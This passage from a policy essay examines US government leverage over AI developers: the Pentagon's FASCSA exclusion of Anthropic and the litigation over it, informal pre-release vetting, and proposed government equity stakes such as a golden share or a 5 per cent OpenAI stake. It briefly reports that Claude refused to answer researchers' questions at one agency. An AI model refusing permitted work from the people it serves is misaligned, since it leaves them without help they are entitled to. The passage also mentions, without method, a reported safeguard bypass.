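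The government's evidence was fairly thin for such a severe measure. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 Act also required malicious intent.

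Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it. The full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

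The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument that the elected president and Congress, not Anthropic, should decide what the armed forces may do. But it could have acted on that argument by cancelling the contract and buying from another company. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, thinks blacklisting Anthropic would also show other companies how far the government will go. The appeals ruling may let the government use the 2018 Act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

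However, the pressure failed as a way to get control of an AI model. The Pentagon did not get an unrestricted Claude, and it gave up a model it had used in classified systems. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A company with millions of other customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, though one that lived mainly on defence contracts probably could not.

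### Voluntary checks before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to powerful models before release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how the approach worked in its first weeks. After Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards on an Anthropic model, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated with several agencies, which sometimes disagreed with one another, before releasing their latest models widely. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release.

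Sam Altman of OpenAI called the process "very productive". He may have meant it, but OpenAI will need the government's goodwill for its next model, so he is unlikely to complain in public. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said there was far too much confusion about how the White House vetted models.

This kind of pressure costs the government little money and gives it an early look at new models and, in practice, some influence over when they are released. But the government needs people who can understand the models. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, had an operating budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan gave it.

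Informal pressure also lacks most of the limits that Congress can write into a licensing law. Under such a law, a company can know which tests it must pass and how long the agency has to decide, and it can appeal a refusal. If the company instead agrees to delay a model because officials have mentioned export controls, there is no formal decision to appeal. It probably cannot claim compensation for a taking either, because it still owns everything it owned before.

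The courts restrain some informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the gun-rights group to sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views. The California judge protected Anthropic on a similar principle. But these cases help only companies that can show officials punished their speech, and they take time. Anthropic waited almost six months to win in California, and a frontier model goes out of date in about that time.

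### What the government's shares control

In August 2025 Trump called for Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over his past ties to China. Within days Intel agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of the company in return for up to $8.9 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government had already promised Intel that money as grants. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

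The government's Intel shares were worth as much as $61 billion at one point and about $41 billion in late October 2026, more than four times what it had paid, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But the shares gave the government almost no formal say in how Intel made chips.

The government got more control over U.S. Steel for less money. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm in 2025, the Trump administration demanded a "golden share" as a condition of approving the sale. This single share pays no dividend, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the publication of model weights or a sale to foreigners. To get one without paying, the government would have to offer something the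 company wanted, such as approval of a large foreign investment.

Trump extended the idea to AI developers on 5 June 2026, telling reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The next day, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen 2026) reported that the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Altman also suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a public fund.

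Such a stake would have been worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. It would be a tenth of what Senator Sanders wants to take by law, and a company that gave it willingly would have no reason to sue.

It would also give the government very little control. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the directors. A shareholder with 5 per cent can't demand a copy of the weights or stop the release of a model. Even a seat at board meetings may not help much, as the Navy found with RCA.

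In November 2026 Trump began to talk about taking a stake in Nvidia. "Maybe I should do it," he said, adding that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). He also told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'* reports that the White House later said people should take the idea seriously, and that Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 5 per cent. Nvidia supplies almost every American AI developer, so influence over it would reach further than influence over OpenAI. But the government already has much of that influence without owning a share, because it decides which foreign customers may buy Nvidia's best chips.

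### The state as owner and regulator

Under Trump, the federal government had acquired stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, according to a Cato Institute count cited by CBS News. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares this to a referee having a personal stake in the teams. The government could favour companies it partly owns when it awards contracts or enforces rules, and their competitors would have reason to suspect favouritism even when it acted fairly. Trump's own Nvidia holdings, worth tens of millions of dollars, strengthen this concern, although the White House says outside firms manage them independently.

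Congress approved the best-known earlier equity stakes, which the government took in banks it rescued in 2008, but DeHaven says it did not approve the newer ones. Mint reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of these deals untested. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027.

A stake in an AI developer would create an unusually large financial conflict of interest. Suppose the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, worth $43 billion, and government testers found that a new model was dangerously good at hacking. If delaying the model cut OpenAI's share price by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $4.3 billion in value, nearly 300 times CAISI's annual budget. The testers would feel pressure to be lenient even if nobody ordered them to be, because they would know how much money their report could lose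 the government.

A fund with equal stakes in all the leading developers, as Altman suggested, would reduce the government's temptation to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. But it would also give the government a reason to regulate all of them leniently and to protect them from newcomers and open-weight models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest from 1954 to 1974, when it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power.

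The government could lessen the problem by putting its shares in a separate fund that had no votes and no contact with regulators. It would then share in the profits without controlling the companies. That might satisfy people who think the public deserves a return on AI, but it would not address the concerns of people who want state ownership because they think AI is dangerous.
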